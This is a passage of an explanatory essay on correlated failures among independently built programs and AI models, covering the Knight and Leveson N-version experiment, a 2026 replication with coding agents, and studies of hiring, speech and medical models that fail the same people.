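The critics also thought the task was too small. The programs ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines, and Avizienis and Lyu contrasted the short specification with the 64-page one they had used in an experiment with the aerospace company Honeywell. Knight and Leveson answered that both tasks were tiny by industrial standards, since a medium-sized industrial program has 50,000 to 100,000 lines. The Honeywell specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers less freedom to differ. In their original paper, Knight and Leveson had accepted that their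 results applied only to duplicating small parts of a large system. They expected cost to limit duplication to such parts anyway.

Critics also argued that other experiments had found few shared mistakes. The Honeywell experiment had found only one identical pair among 82 faults before the programs passed acceptance. Knight and Leveson pointed out that counting identical faults does not measure coincident failures, and that nobody had tested those programs for independence. After acceptance, testing revealed five more faults, two of them identical. Five is a very small number, but the higher proportion of identical faults is what one would expect if testing removes individual slips more easily than shared misunderstandings, which the people who write the tests may also hold.

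A single task is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and Knight and Leveson wrote that their result might or might not extend to other programs. A NASA group led by David Eckhardt and including Kelly then studied twenty versions of another aerospace application. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, sixty programmers from four universities had developed and certified these versions. Knight and Leveson say the group reached the same conclusion about independence as they had.

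Douglas Hoover and Daryl McCullough of Odyssey Research Associates later raised a more technical objection in *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994). When a calculation lands almost exactly on a limit, rounding can determine whether the answer is true or false. Two programs that use the same sound method may then both disagree with a gold program that uses a different one. Knight and Leveson would have recorded this as a coincident failure even though neither program was faulty. Hoover and McCullough also did not accept that comparing cosines was a mistake, since a program usually has to compute the cosine before it can find the angle. They proposed running the gold program several times with slightly altered comparisons and accepting any answer that one of those runs gave.

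This is a good reason to doubt some of the recorded failures. But rounding would have to account for nine-tenths of the 1,255 coincident failures to bring them down to the expected 126. The cosine comparison, the one fault that ORA specifically defended, accounts for eight. Overlooking the 180-degree case is a geometry error that doesn't depend on how a computer rounds.

### The same specification, given to coding agents

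A coding agent combines a language model with a *harness*, the software that lets the model edit files and run commands. Ron and colleagues used 23 such combinations, with five harnesses: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. Each combination wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. The researchers gave the agents the original specification word for word, fifteen sample inputs with answers, and the six-digit comparison function, but suggested no algorithm.

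Forty-eight of the agents' programs handled 200 random inputs correctly and entered the main test. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 produced no usable program, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and four produced programs that gave wrong answers. Shape of Code notes that the agents had no chance to repair rejected programs. All 27 of the students' programs eventually passed.

Ron and colleagues wrote a new reference program and ran the 48 versions on a million inputs. Twenty-seven versions never failed. Two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently (z = 29.2).

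Failures remained correlated when the programming language changed. The versions written in Rust failed together on 419 inputs, although independence would have produced about five. The totals for Pascal and Python were also exactly 419, against expected totals of about three and 24. Failures were also correlated across harnesses, and 87 pairs of programs from different harnesses failed on exactly the same inputs.

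### A circle that is too large

Most of the failures came from two of the fifteen conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Each requires the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three points, instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

If all the angles of the triangle are smaller than 90 degrees, the two circles are the same. If one angle is larger than 90 degrees, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (5, 1) and (10, 0) form a long, flat triangle. A circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains all three, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. With a radius limit of 8, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle will give the wrong answer.

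Flat triangles are common, but this mistake caused few failures because of how the specification defines the conditions. Condition 9 holds if at least one set of three points does *not* fit. If some other set really doesn't fit, a program that also misjudges a flat triangle still gives the right answer. The mistake causes a failure only when every set fits and the program wrongly rejects one. A fault that affects 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of getting past 200 random tests.

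Human programmers have made this mistake too. The Syracuse University students whose code ORA checked wrote their program to the same specification, and it always used the circumcircle. We can't tell from this one earlier program how common the mistake is among people.

### Reconstructing the difficulty function for the agents

Ron and colleagues report totals and distributions but do not list each version's failures. Their data are detailed enough to reconstruct the following figures, which do not appear in the paper.

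The starting point is the phi coefficient, φ, the ordinary correlation between two versions' lists of passes and failures. It equals 1 when both fail on exactly the same inputs. Among the 21 versions that failed at least once, Ron and colleagues found 121 pairs with a φ of 1. A group of 16 identical versions would supply 120 of these pairs, and a separate pair would supply the last. The following failure counts fit:

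- 16 versions fail on the same 419 inputs and no others
- One version fails on those 419 and on 550 others, and another fails on those 419 and on 10,050 others
- Two versions fail on the same 10 inputs, which are not among the 419
- One version fails on 435 inputs where no other version fails
- 27 versions never fail

These counts give an average of 387.44 failures per version, 115.36 expected coincident failures and 429 observed ones, which exactly match the published figures. They also reproduce the published results for each language. Of the 18 versions that fail on the 419 inputs, eight are written in Rust, five in Pascal and five in Python. The counts are also consistent with the published results of voting among three versions.

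| Versions that fail, out of 48 | Inputs | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 988,536 | 0 |
| 1 | 11,035 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 18 | 419 | 0.38 |

The Rust programs failed only on conditions 9 and 14, so the circle mistake must matter on all 419 inputs. The students' difficulty function declines gradually from the hardest inputs to the easier ones because it combines the effects of many faults. The agents' function has one large step, nearly all of which comes from a single fault.

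The size of this step depends on which agents one counts. None of the eleven admitted Codex programs failed on any input, so the estimated difficulty of the 419 inputs would be zero for a population of only those programs. It would be 0.49 for the 37 programs from the other four harnesses.

### Comparing students and agents

| | Students, 1986 | Agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
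| Versions with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per version, per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected under independence | 126 | 115 |
| Ratio of observed to expected | 10 | 3.7 |
| Joint failures of an average pair, per million inputs | 13 | 57 |
| Expected under independence | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Ratio of observed to expected | 36 | 550 |

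The agents' programs were closer to independence than the students' when measured by the number of inputs on which at least two versions failed, but much further from it when measured by the average pair. The second measure is a better guide to how useful a backup would be. When one student's program fails on an input, another chosen at random has about a 2% chance of failing on it too, compared with about 15% for the agents' programs.

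The ratios differ mostly because the total counts each of the 419 inputs only once, even though 18 versions failed on each, making 153 failing pairs per input. One very unreliable version, with 10,469 failures, also raised the expected total. It accounts for almost three-quarters of the 115 coincident failures expected under independence.

Comparing the failure rates is a poor way to judge whether agents or students write better programs, because the two experiments used different input distributions and different reference programs. Knight and Leveson drew their inputs from a profile that Boeing engineers considered realistic, while Ron and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from the possible inputs.

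The 2026 result also rests on narrower evidence. Correcting the circle mistake on the 419 inputs would leave ten coincident failures in the reconstruction, about as many as we would expect in total if the versions failed independently. Those ten would still not look independent, because they all belong to one pair of versions, each of which fails only ten times in a million. But almost all the evidence of dependence among the agents comes from one mistake in one task, and each agent attempted the program only once in each language. Repeating the experiment with agents removes the objection that the programmers were students, but not the objection that the task is small and unusual.

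### Hard geometry and ambiguous wording

In both experiments, programmers mishandled special geometric cases and comparisons where a value was very close to a limit. The Syracuse students and the agents both made the circle mistake. The 1986 students and the agents also had trouble comparing angles, though in different ways.

Some of the agents' trouble with angles came from the specification. Conditions 3 and 10 concern the angle at a middle point, which can be measured clockwise or anticlockwise. If one measurement gives 100 degrees, the other gives 260. The specification's glossary allows either, on the grounds that both lead to the same result in these conditions. That is true in exact arithmetic, but the results can differ when values are compared to six digits.

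Suppose a condition holds if the angle is below 0.141593 radians or, measured the other way round, above 6.14159. An angle one millionth of a radian below the limit rounds to 0.141592, so the program finds that the condition holds. Measured the other way, the angle and the limit both round to 6.14159, so the program finds that it doesn't. The reference program used the smaller angle, and some versions that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote used the larger one. Ron and colleagues recorded the disagreements as failures, although the specification allowed either angle. ORA had described this problem 32 years earlier.

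The circle mistake does not fit Ron and colleagues' conclusion that weaknesses in the specification caused most of the errors. The specification refers to points that cannot all lie within or on a circle of a given radius, and this wording has only one reasonable meaning. In the reconstruction, 419 of the 429 coincident failures occur on inputs associated with circles, so ambiguity about angles can explain at most the other ten.

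Knight and Leveson similarly judged that none of the shared faults in their experiment came from ambiguous or missing wording in the specification, which they had revised after its use in the earlier experiment. ORA disagreed about inputs where points nearly coincide. For one condition, the program must measure the distance from a point to the line through two others, or to those two points if they are identical. When the two are almost identical, a tiny movement of either can rotate the line and greatly change the distance. The specification gives no guidance for this case.

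Neither experiment varied the specification, so neither can show how many shared mistakes a different wording would have prevented. People have often suggested that using one specification for every version causes much of the overlap, but according to Shape of Code, no known published study has tested this.

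## Deployed models that fail the same people

Knight and Leveson's programs failed on radar readings, but deployed models often process data from or about a person, such as a job applicant, a patient or someone talking to a phone. That person may deal with several companies' models. An audit of nine commercial systems from 2020 to 2022 found that they failed on the same inputs much more often than they would if their failures were independent. Typically, when the best of three systems failed on an input, both of the others also failed about half the time.

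Developers usually judge models one at a time, by how often each is wrong. A job applicant cares more about whether at least one employer will say yes. Toups and colleagues use *ecosystem-level analysis* to mean studying all the models a person might encounter.

### Why failure by every model is worse

The harm is greatest when a person has no alternative. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that applying to several employers seems to give a person several chances, but gives them closer to one if the employers' models make the same mistakes.

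The harm can also compound. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that long periods of unemployment use up savings, damage health and make later interviews less likely. Repeated rejection may lead people to stop looking for work.

Companies can't easily notice systemic failures because each sees only its own decisions. An employer, for example, cannot tell which of its rejected applicants every other employer has also rejected. Toups and colleagues add that no single company is responsible for these failures, so none has much reason to act alone.

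A patient may not benefit when only one of several models is right. A job applicant knows which employer made an offer, but a patient who gets three different diagnoses from three models may have no way to tell which is correct. Counting only the people whom every model fails can therefore understate the harm in medicine.

### The failure matrix and the homogenization ratio

Toups and colleagues record outcomes in a *failure matrix*, a table with a row for each person and a column for each model. An entry is 1 if the model fails that person and 0 if it doesn't. Here is a small example with three speech recognisers:

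| Person | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Emi | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column's average is that model's failure rate, which is 20% for A and 40% for B and C. A row of all 1s is a systemic failure. The *systemic failure rate* is the share of such rows, here one in five, or 20%.

This rate is hard to compare between markets, because inaccurate models will all fail the same person fairly often by chance. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, therefore divide it by the product of the models' failure rates, which is the independence baseline. The result is the *homogenization ratio*:

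H = systemic failure rate / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ to fₖ are the failure rates of the k models. In the example, the baseline is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 3.2%, so H is 6.25. An H of 1 is what independent failures would produce, and an H of 0 means that every person has at least one model that works for them. For two models, H is the ratio of joint failures to the baseline in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, so uneven difficulty alone can raise it above 1.

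Researchers often cannot follow individuals from one company to another, for instance because of privacy rules. For such cases, Bommasani and colleagues offer a second version of the ratio that needs only each model's failure rate for each group of people. Suppose two models each fail 10% of one group and 30% of another group of the same size. Multiplying the two models' rates within each group gives joint failure rates of 1% and 9%, which average 5%. Each model fails 20% of people overall, so the baseline is 4% and the ratio is 1.25. This version treats the models as independent within each group, so it misses any tendency to fail the same members of a group.

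Researchers also have to decide what counts as a failure. For a speech recogniser, it is a wrong transcription. In hiring, there may be no agreed right answer, so researchers may count every rejection as a failure, including justified ones. Bommasani and colleagues point out, for example, that law firms have good reason to reject applicants who have not passed the bar exam.

### Nine commercial systems, 2020 to 2022

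Toups and colleagues used HAPI, a collection of predictions that Lingjiao Chen and colleagues gathered each year from 2020 to 2022. The predictions came from systems that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++ sold to other businesses. Three systems identified emotions in photographs of faces, three recognised spoken commands, and three judged whether a text was favourable or unfavourable. The three tasks had eleven test datasets in total.

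The table shows five of the eleven. The last column is the homogenization ratio.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB (faces) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |
| DIGIT (spoken digits) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| WAIMAI (takeaway reviews) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
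| SHOP (shopping reviews) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.09% | 3.9% | 43 |
| FLUENT (spoken commands) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 260 |

Systemic failures exceeded the baseline on all eleven datasets. In FLUENT, which contains 30,000 recordings, every system failed on the same 300 or so, compared with about one expected if the systems had failed independently.

The ratio is generally largest where the systems are most accurate, partly because of how it is calculated. Three systems cannot all fail more often than the best one does, which limits the ratio to 7.5 on RAFDB and nearly 500 on FLUENT. The actual ratios, 4 and 260, are each a little over half of the limit, meaning that the other two systems both failed on a little over half of the inputs the best one got wrong. The difference between the ratios therefore does not show that the speech systems' mistakes were more closely linked than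 the face systems'.

That share is more useful than the ratio to someone whom one system has just failed. When the most accurate system failed, the other two also failed 49% of the time on average across the eleven datasets, compared with 26% when the least accurate system failed. A customer therefore has less to gain from switching after the best product fails them than after the worst one does.

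The rows in this audit were photographs, recordings and reviews, not people, so a systemic failure means that three systems failed on one item. They might have succeeded on another recording of the same speaker.

The size of the excess also depends on the choice of baseline. Toups and colleagues chose independence, reasoning that what is hard for a model may be easy for a person. They had no trouble labelling a random sample of the faces that all three systems misread. A baseline that allowed some inputs to be harder than others would leave a smaller excess, and they show that a simple one, with only easy and hard inputs, can come much closer to the data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline and on which models and questions researchers include. Changing the baseline does not affect how many items every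 system failed on, but adding or removing models or questions can.

### Improvements that missed the shared failures

Toups and colleagues examined whether systemic failures disappear as companies improve their models. They looked at every case where a system's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next, and checked which of the first year's errors the system got right in the second.

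On average, the other two systems had both failed on 27% of the items that the system could have improved on, but on only 10% of the items where it did improve. The pattern held with higher and lower thresholds for an improvement.

Amazon's system for judging reviews is a striking example. Its error rate on WAIMAI fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021.

| Amazon's results on WAIMAI | Share of its errors in 2020 | Share of the errors it corrected by 2021 |
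|---|---|---|
| Baidu and Google both right | 34.1% | 64.7% |
| Baidu and Google both wrong | 36.7% | 11.6% |

The system stopped making errors on 78 reviews that all three systems had got wrong, but it started making errors on 78 others that the other two already got wrong. Its changes therefore produced no net reduction in systemic failures, although its total errors on the 12,000 reviews fell by about 300 over the same year.

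This does not show that developers neglected the people whom every system failed. An item that two other systems get right is probably easy, and easy items may take the least work to fix. Toups and colleagues also found that when a system got worse, its new errors fell disproportionately on items that the other systems already got wrong. Uneven difficulty could explain both patterns, because a system that changes is less likely to correct an error on a hard item and more likely to introduce one.

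Wrong labels in the test data could also contribute. If a dataset lists a favourable review as unfavourable, three accurate systems will all be marked wrong on it, and making them more accurate will not help.

### Skin tone and second opinions

Toups and colleagues also compared two well-known models, ModelDerm and DeepDerm, with two board-certified dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions. Biopsies had established whether each lesion was malignant.

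The two models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often on the darkest skin than they would have if their errors were independent, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest skin. A second model was therefore a less useful check for patients with dark skin, even apart from any difference in each model's accuracy. Among the dermatologists, the gap between actual and expected joint failures did not differ significantly between skin tones.

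But the two dermatologists failed together even more than the models did. Both were wrong on 155 of the 656 photographs, or 24%, and exactly one was wrong on another 145. On average, each was wrong about 35% of the time, and if their errors were independent, both would be wrong at most 12% of the time. These results cover only two models and two doctors, so they may not hold for others, and a doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient. Still, the results show that replacing a model with a person does not guarantee an independent second opinion.

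If models' errors overlap more in one group than in another, they can create an inequality that testing each model separately would miss. Suppose two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of the good applicants in each of two groups, so each lender treats the groups equally. If the lenders reject the same people in the first group and different people in the second, 10% of the first group's good applicants can't get a loan from either lender, while every good applicant in the second can get one.

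*Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that inequality may grow when decision-makers' rankings agree more about one group than another. In experiments, *Fairness under Competition* (2025) found that adjusting each firm's model to make it fair often made outcomes across all the firms less fair.

### Job applicants and a single vendor

In their 2026 hiring study, Bommasani and colleagues followed real applicants across employers. Their data came from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games measuring traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The data cover 3.4 million people who applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

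To build a model for a job, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 people who already did that job for the client. It trained the model to tell these people apart from random people in its database. On average, the models did not recommend 42% of applications, and recruiters were unlikely to consider those further.

Of the people who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four. Of those who applied for ten, the models rejected 4% for all ten. If the models had independently rejected 42% of applicants for each position, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate for their baseline, and also found that clearly more people were rejected every time than the baseline predicted. However, the 4% is only about 20 people, since most people applied for just one position and 522 applied for exactly ten.

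The models always give the same score to the same game results, so the researchers could also find out how people would have fared in jobs they never applied for. They ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. Because people apply for only some jobs, the researchers also sampled from jobs that shared applicants with the ones each person had chosen. Each person needed 25 applications before fewer than 0.1% of people were rejected from every job, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

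These models were much less independent than the student programs or the nine commercial systems. One company built them all from largely the same games, and 42 of them served more than one employer. An applicant's game results stayed in use for 330 days, so one bad performance could count against them in every application during that time. The researchers also had no measure of who would have done the jobs well, so they counted rejections rather than mistakes.

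For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies. The share of these applicants who heard back from no company was close to what would be expected if the companies responded independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the higher-than-expected share in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to screening by a single provider.

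The comparison is weak evidence for this, because Kline's team designed the applications to be equally appealing apart from the traits under study, such as race and age. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts independent failures when all inputs are about equally hard, whoever does the screening. Real applicants differ far more, and human recruiters might well reject the same ones.

### Language models from several companies

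In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated hiring markets in which every firm had the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of applicants.

If every firm used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview, no matter how many firms there were. If 20 firms each ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get none. When each of the 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, far fewer than with one shared model but far more than if the firms had ranked at random. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuited to the job.

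Not every interview leads to a job, however, and a firm that loses its first choice can hire someone else. Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which each firm hired one person. When all the firms used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the most popular applicants received many offers and could choose between them. The firms they turned down then hired other people.

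*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether having everyone use one algorithm raises the risk of systemic exclusion. When the number of places is fixed, rejecting one person everywhere leaves a place for someone else, so correlated decisions may change who is left out more than how many people are. This reasoning does not apply to medicine, because missing one patient's tumour does not give anyone else a better diagnosis.

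Lending often appears in this debate alongside hiring, but there seems to be no published study that follows the same borrowers across several lenders' models.

### Speech and medical images in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests have found that speech recognition systems share some failures and differ in others. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested eleven dictation systems on the same audio. Systems with similar error rates made different kinds of mistakes, and some left out many whispered words that others transcribed. But every system made errors on Saudi and Emirati Arabic. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) found that commercial recognisers handled different features of speech badly, but all had trouble with varied vowel pronunciations.

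These findings are about groups. Even if every system does badly on a dialect, each may misunderstand different sentences, so a speaker could still gain something by switching systems.

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave 32 real medical cases, most with an X-ray or other image, to seven AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. All seven failed on 11 cases (34%). If their failures were independent, we would expect all seven to fail on about 19% of cases, given their individual failure rates. All seven also passed one case, which would almost never happen if they were independent.

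The assistants often made the same mistake. In one hip X-ray, all seven missed a hidden second fracture. In another case, a 73-year-old woman had knee pain after a fall, three years after a knee replacement. All seven failed, but those that diagnosed a fracture disagreed whether it was in the thigh bone or the shin bone. A second opinion might have warned her that something was wrong, but it would not have given her the right answer.

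Doctors chose the cases because they expected them to defeat AI systems, so the 34% doesn't measure how often all seven fail in ordinary use. It is also uncertain how far the 34% exceeds the rate expected if the systems failed independently. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 20% to 52%, and six scenarios appeared in two formats, so one patient accounts for two of the 11 cases. The study did not test doctors on the same cases. Sharma and colleagues attribute the shared failures to similar training data, but choosing hard cases could produce the same pattern.

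In *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs*, Tushar and Rubin (2026) tested publicly available models, rather than products in clinical use, on a much larger set of images, tens of thousands of computer-generated lung scans. Four of the models all missed the nodule in 50.5% of the scans that contained one, compared with the 38.4% expected if their misses were independent. On tasks where joint misses were rarer, the ratio of observed to expected joint misses rose to between 3.7 and 15.7. As in the commercial audit, lower failure rates allow higher ratios.

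Studies that report only each product's accuracy cannot show how much a second product would help. *Identifying a Critical Blind Spot* compared two commercial lung nodule detectors with the consensus of radiologists. One missed 13% of nodules and the other 14%. Most of the misses were faint, hazy patches, which are more likely than solid nodules to be cancerous if they persist.

With those failure rates, the share of nodules that both systems miss could be anywhere from 0% to 13%, and it would be 1.8% if their errors were independent. Finding the true figure means comparing their errors case by case. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), current reporting standards for clinical AI do not appear to require this comparison.

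## Telling shared difficulty from shared construction

Comparing two nodule detectors case by case would show how often they miss the same nodule, but not why. Some nodules may be so faint that any detector would miss them. Or the two detectors may share a weakness because the companies trained them on the same scans or adapted the same published model.

When two detectors miss the same nodules, the best remedy depends on the cause. If the nodules are too faint, a third detector will probably miss them too, and the hospital would do better to take sharper scans. If the detectors share a weakness, a third one built from different data might find what they miss. Either cause would make the detectors fail together more often than if their failures were independent, so researchers need other evidence to tell the causes apart.

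### A difficulty function with two levels

Toups and colleagues tested how far difficulty alone could explain the overlap in failures in their audit of commercial systems. They assumed that a fraction α of the inputs is hard and the rest are easy. Each system's failure rate is 1 + Δ times its average on hard inputs and 1 − αΔ / (1 − α) times its average on easy ones, which keeps its overall rate unchanged. Among inputs of the same type, the systems in this model fail independently. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, this is a difficulty function θ(x) with two levels, scaled to each system's average failure rate.

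For RAFDB, one of the sets of face photographs in the audit, α = 0.3 and Δ = 1.4 give failure rates of 2.4 times the average on hard photographs and 0.4 times the average on easy ones.

| | Hard photographs (30%) | Easy photographs (70%) | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 fails | 67.9% | 11.3% | 28.3% |
| System 2 fails | 82.3% | 13.7% | 34.3% |
| System 3 fails | 93.1% | 15.5% | 38.8% |
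| All three fail | 52.1% | 0.2% | 15.8% |

The audit found that all three systems failed on 15.2% of the photographs, compared with the 3.8% expected if their failures were independent. Uneven difficulty could therefore account for the whole excess on RAFDB, even if the systems shared no data or components.

Toups and colleagues fitted α and Δ to each of the eleven datasets. Typically, about a quarter of the inputs had to be about 3.5 times as hard as the average, which they considered quite extreme. The easy inputs would then have only a sixth of the average failure rate, so the hard inputs would be 21 times as hard as the easy ones.

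A close match is weak evidence that the inputs divide this way. With three systems, the number that fail on an input can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The shares of inputs in these four groups must add up to 100%, and the systems' error rates fix the average number of failures. That leaves only two quantities for the model to match with its two adjustable numbers.

On some datasets, however, no choice of α and Δ can explain how often all the systems fail together, because a failure rate cannot exceed 100%. In FLUENT, the set of spoken commands, the least accurate system failed on 8.1% of recordings. In the most extreme case, it always fails on a hard 8.1% and never fails elsewhere. Those recordings are then about 12 times as hard as the average, so the other two systems fail on about 23% and 31% of them. All three would fail together on at most about 0.6% of recordings, but the audit found 1.0%. Adding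 more levels of difficulty doesn't raise this limit, and the joint failure rates in YELP and DIGIT also exceed their limits.

This rules out the assumption that difficulty multiplies every system's failure rate by the same factor. Difficulty could still be the cause, because an accurate system may fail on the worst recordings almost as often as an inaccurate one does.

### The dispute over the baseline

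Despite this exercise, Toups and colleagues kept independence as their main baseline, because a measure corrected for difficulty would depend on whose judgment of difficulty it used. They also pointed out that the cause doesn't change the harm, since someone whom every employer rejects is out of work either way.

The opposing view is that assuming independence is not neutral, because it implies that all inputs are equally hard, as Eckhardt and Lee observed. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* applies the same reasoning to claims of *monoculture*, where many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Any variation in difficulty between inputs looks like monoculture unless the analysis corrects for it.

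Much of this disagreement disappears once it is clear what the measurement is for. Researchers need a baseline only when they want to attribute shared failures to shared components, and a baseline that assumes independent failures is too low for that.

But correcting for difficulty can also remove too much. Suppose two companies sell exact copies of one program. Give each input a difficulty of 1 if the program fails on it and 0 if it doesn't. The copies then satisfy the definition of independence on every input, because 1 × 1 = 1 and 0 × 0 = 0. The difficulty-adjusted baseline equals the observed rate of joint failure, so the excess is zero. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* proves more generally that, for any pattern of results, some set of failure probabilities, varying by input and by model, makes the models independent on each input.

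### Difficulty for whom?

θ(x) depends on which systems are counted, so estimating it more accurately would not show whether they fail together because the input is hard or because they were built in similar ways. A quiz question about cricket is hard for most Americans but easy for most Indians. If only Americans take the quiz, their scores cannot show whether the question is hard in general or the players share a gap in their knowledge.

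The coding agents' mistake about circles is a real example of this. Someone who had tested every harness except Codex would have concluded that the affected inputs were hard.

The same could be true of all current machine learning. If every developer trains on text from the web, θ(x) will be high wherever the web is misleading, and this shared error will look like a property of the inputs. Separating shared difficulty from shared construction requires either a measure of difficulty from outside the population of systems or an experiment that changes how the systems are built.

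### Comparing models with people

People can provide an outside measure of difficulty because they do not learn from training datasets as models do. In their study of skin photographs, Toups and colleagues grouped the images by how well the two dermatologists had classified them.

On the 356 images that both dermatologists got right, the two models failed together almost exactly as often as they would if their failures were independent. On the 155 that both dermatologists got wrong, the models' failures overlapped even more than they did across the whole set. Images that are hard for both doctors and models therefore seem to explain part of the overlap.

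If the doctors' results fully measured difficulty, the excess should have disappeared in both groups. It may have remained in the harder group because those images still varied in difficulty. Toups and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that the images contained too little information and both models relied on the same few misleading features. In that case, difficulty and shared construction would both contribute, because the hard images would expose a weakness that the models shared.

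They were also puzzled that the two models were both right unusually often on images that both doctors got wrong. This follows from arithmetic if the baseline uses the models' error rates on those images, because with two models and fixed error rates, every additional joint failure requires an additional joint success.

FER+, another set of faces from the commercial audit, allows a larger comparison. Ten people labelled the emotion in each photograph, and the majority label counted as correct. All three commercial systems failed more often on photographs that divided the annotators. But at every level of disagreement, the systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent, even on photographs where all or nearly all the annotators agreed. Ambiguity that people can see therefore explains only part of the shared failures.

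When systems fail on the same inputs that people find easy, the cause need not be shared components. Every product might fail on such a photograph because they were trained on common data, or because no method that engineers now know can handle it. Comparing the products with people can't show which explanation is right.

### Changing what the models share

Experimenters can keep the inputs the same and change what the models have in common. Difficulty should then affect both conditions equally, so a consistent difference in how often the models fail together suggests that what they share is the cause. Toups and colleagues could not do this with commercial systems because the companies disclose very little about how they build them.

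Bommasani and colleagues therefore trained their own models in *Picking on the Same Person* to test what they call the *component-sharing hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that if decision-makers' systems share components, more people will be failed by all of them.

One experiment used US census records to predict whether each person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. A separate model made each prediction, and the researchers counted a systemic failure when all three models were wrong about the same person. They trained the three models either on one shared sample of people or on three separate samples of the same size, drawn from the same population. They ran similar tests on German credit records and on a third dataset, using four kinds of model and averaging over 25 runs.

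The models had nearly identical error rates whether they learned from the same people or from separate samples, but the homogenization ratio was generally higher when they learned from the same people. This is good evidence that sharing data can cause coincident failures. In some cases, though, separate samples produced as much overlap or more. The difference also shrank as the samples grew, because two large samples from one population contain much the same information. If companies each collect plenty of data from the same population, keeping it separate may therefore do little to make their systems' failures independent.

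Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, in three ways:

- *Training from scratch* used only the celebrity photographs.
- *Fine-tuning* started from CLIP, a large published image model, and adjusted all of its internal numbers.
- *Probing* left CLIP unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it.

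The hypothesis predicts the most overlap from probing, since those models share all of CLIP, and the least from training from scratch. Probing did produce more overlap than fine-tuning, but training from scratch produced the most. The researchers suggest that the models trained from scratch all learned the quirks of one small set of photographs, while those based on CLIP had seen far more varied images. If so, this overlap also came from shared data, and a common base model partly protected against it.

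In a similar experiment with text, probing again produced the most overlap. A method that left 99.92% of the base model unchanged produced about as much overlap as fine-tuning, which can change all of it. The number of components two systems share is therefore a poor predictor of how often they will fail together.

### Fitting difficulty first

Examiners have long had to separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the people answering it. *Item response theory* estimates both from a table of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a test-taker's probability p of answering correctly depends on the sum of two numbers:

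log(p / (1 − p)) = ability + easiness

If a question has an easiness of −2, a test-taker with an ability of 1 gets it right 27% of the time, and one with an ability of 3 gets it right 73% of the time. The formula never gives a failure rate above 100%, however hard the question, so it avoids the problem that arose with FLUENT. A common extension multiplies the sum by a number specific to each question, because some questions separate strong test-takers from weak ones more sharply than others.

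When language models take a test, researchers can score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtract the fitted probability of a right answer. The differences are called *residuals*. If two models' residuals tend to rise and fall together, the models agree more than their abilities and the questions' difficulty can explain.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* applies this test to the answers of 72 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 451 models on 11,994 harder ones. When the analysis treated all questions as equally hard, many pairs of models had strongly correlated residuals. When it let difficulty vary between questions, these correlations shrank greatly and some became slightly negative.

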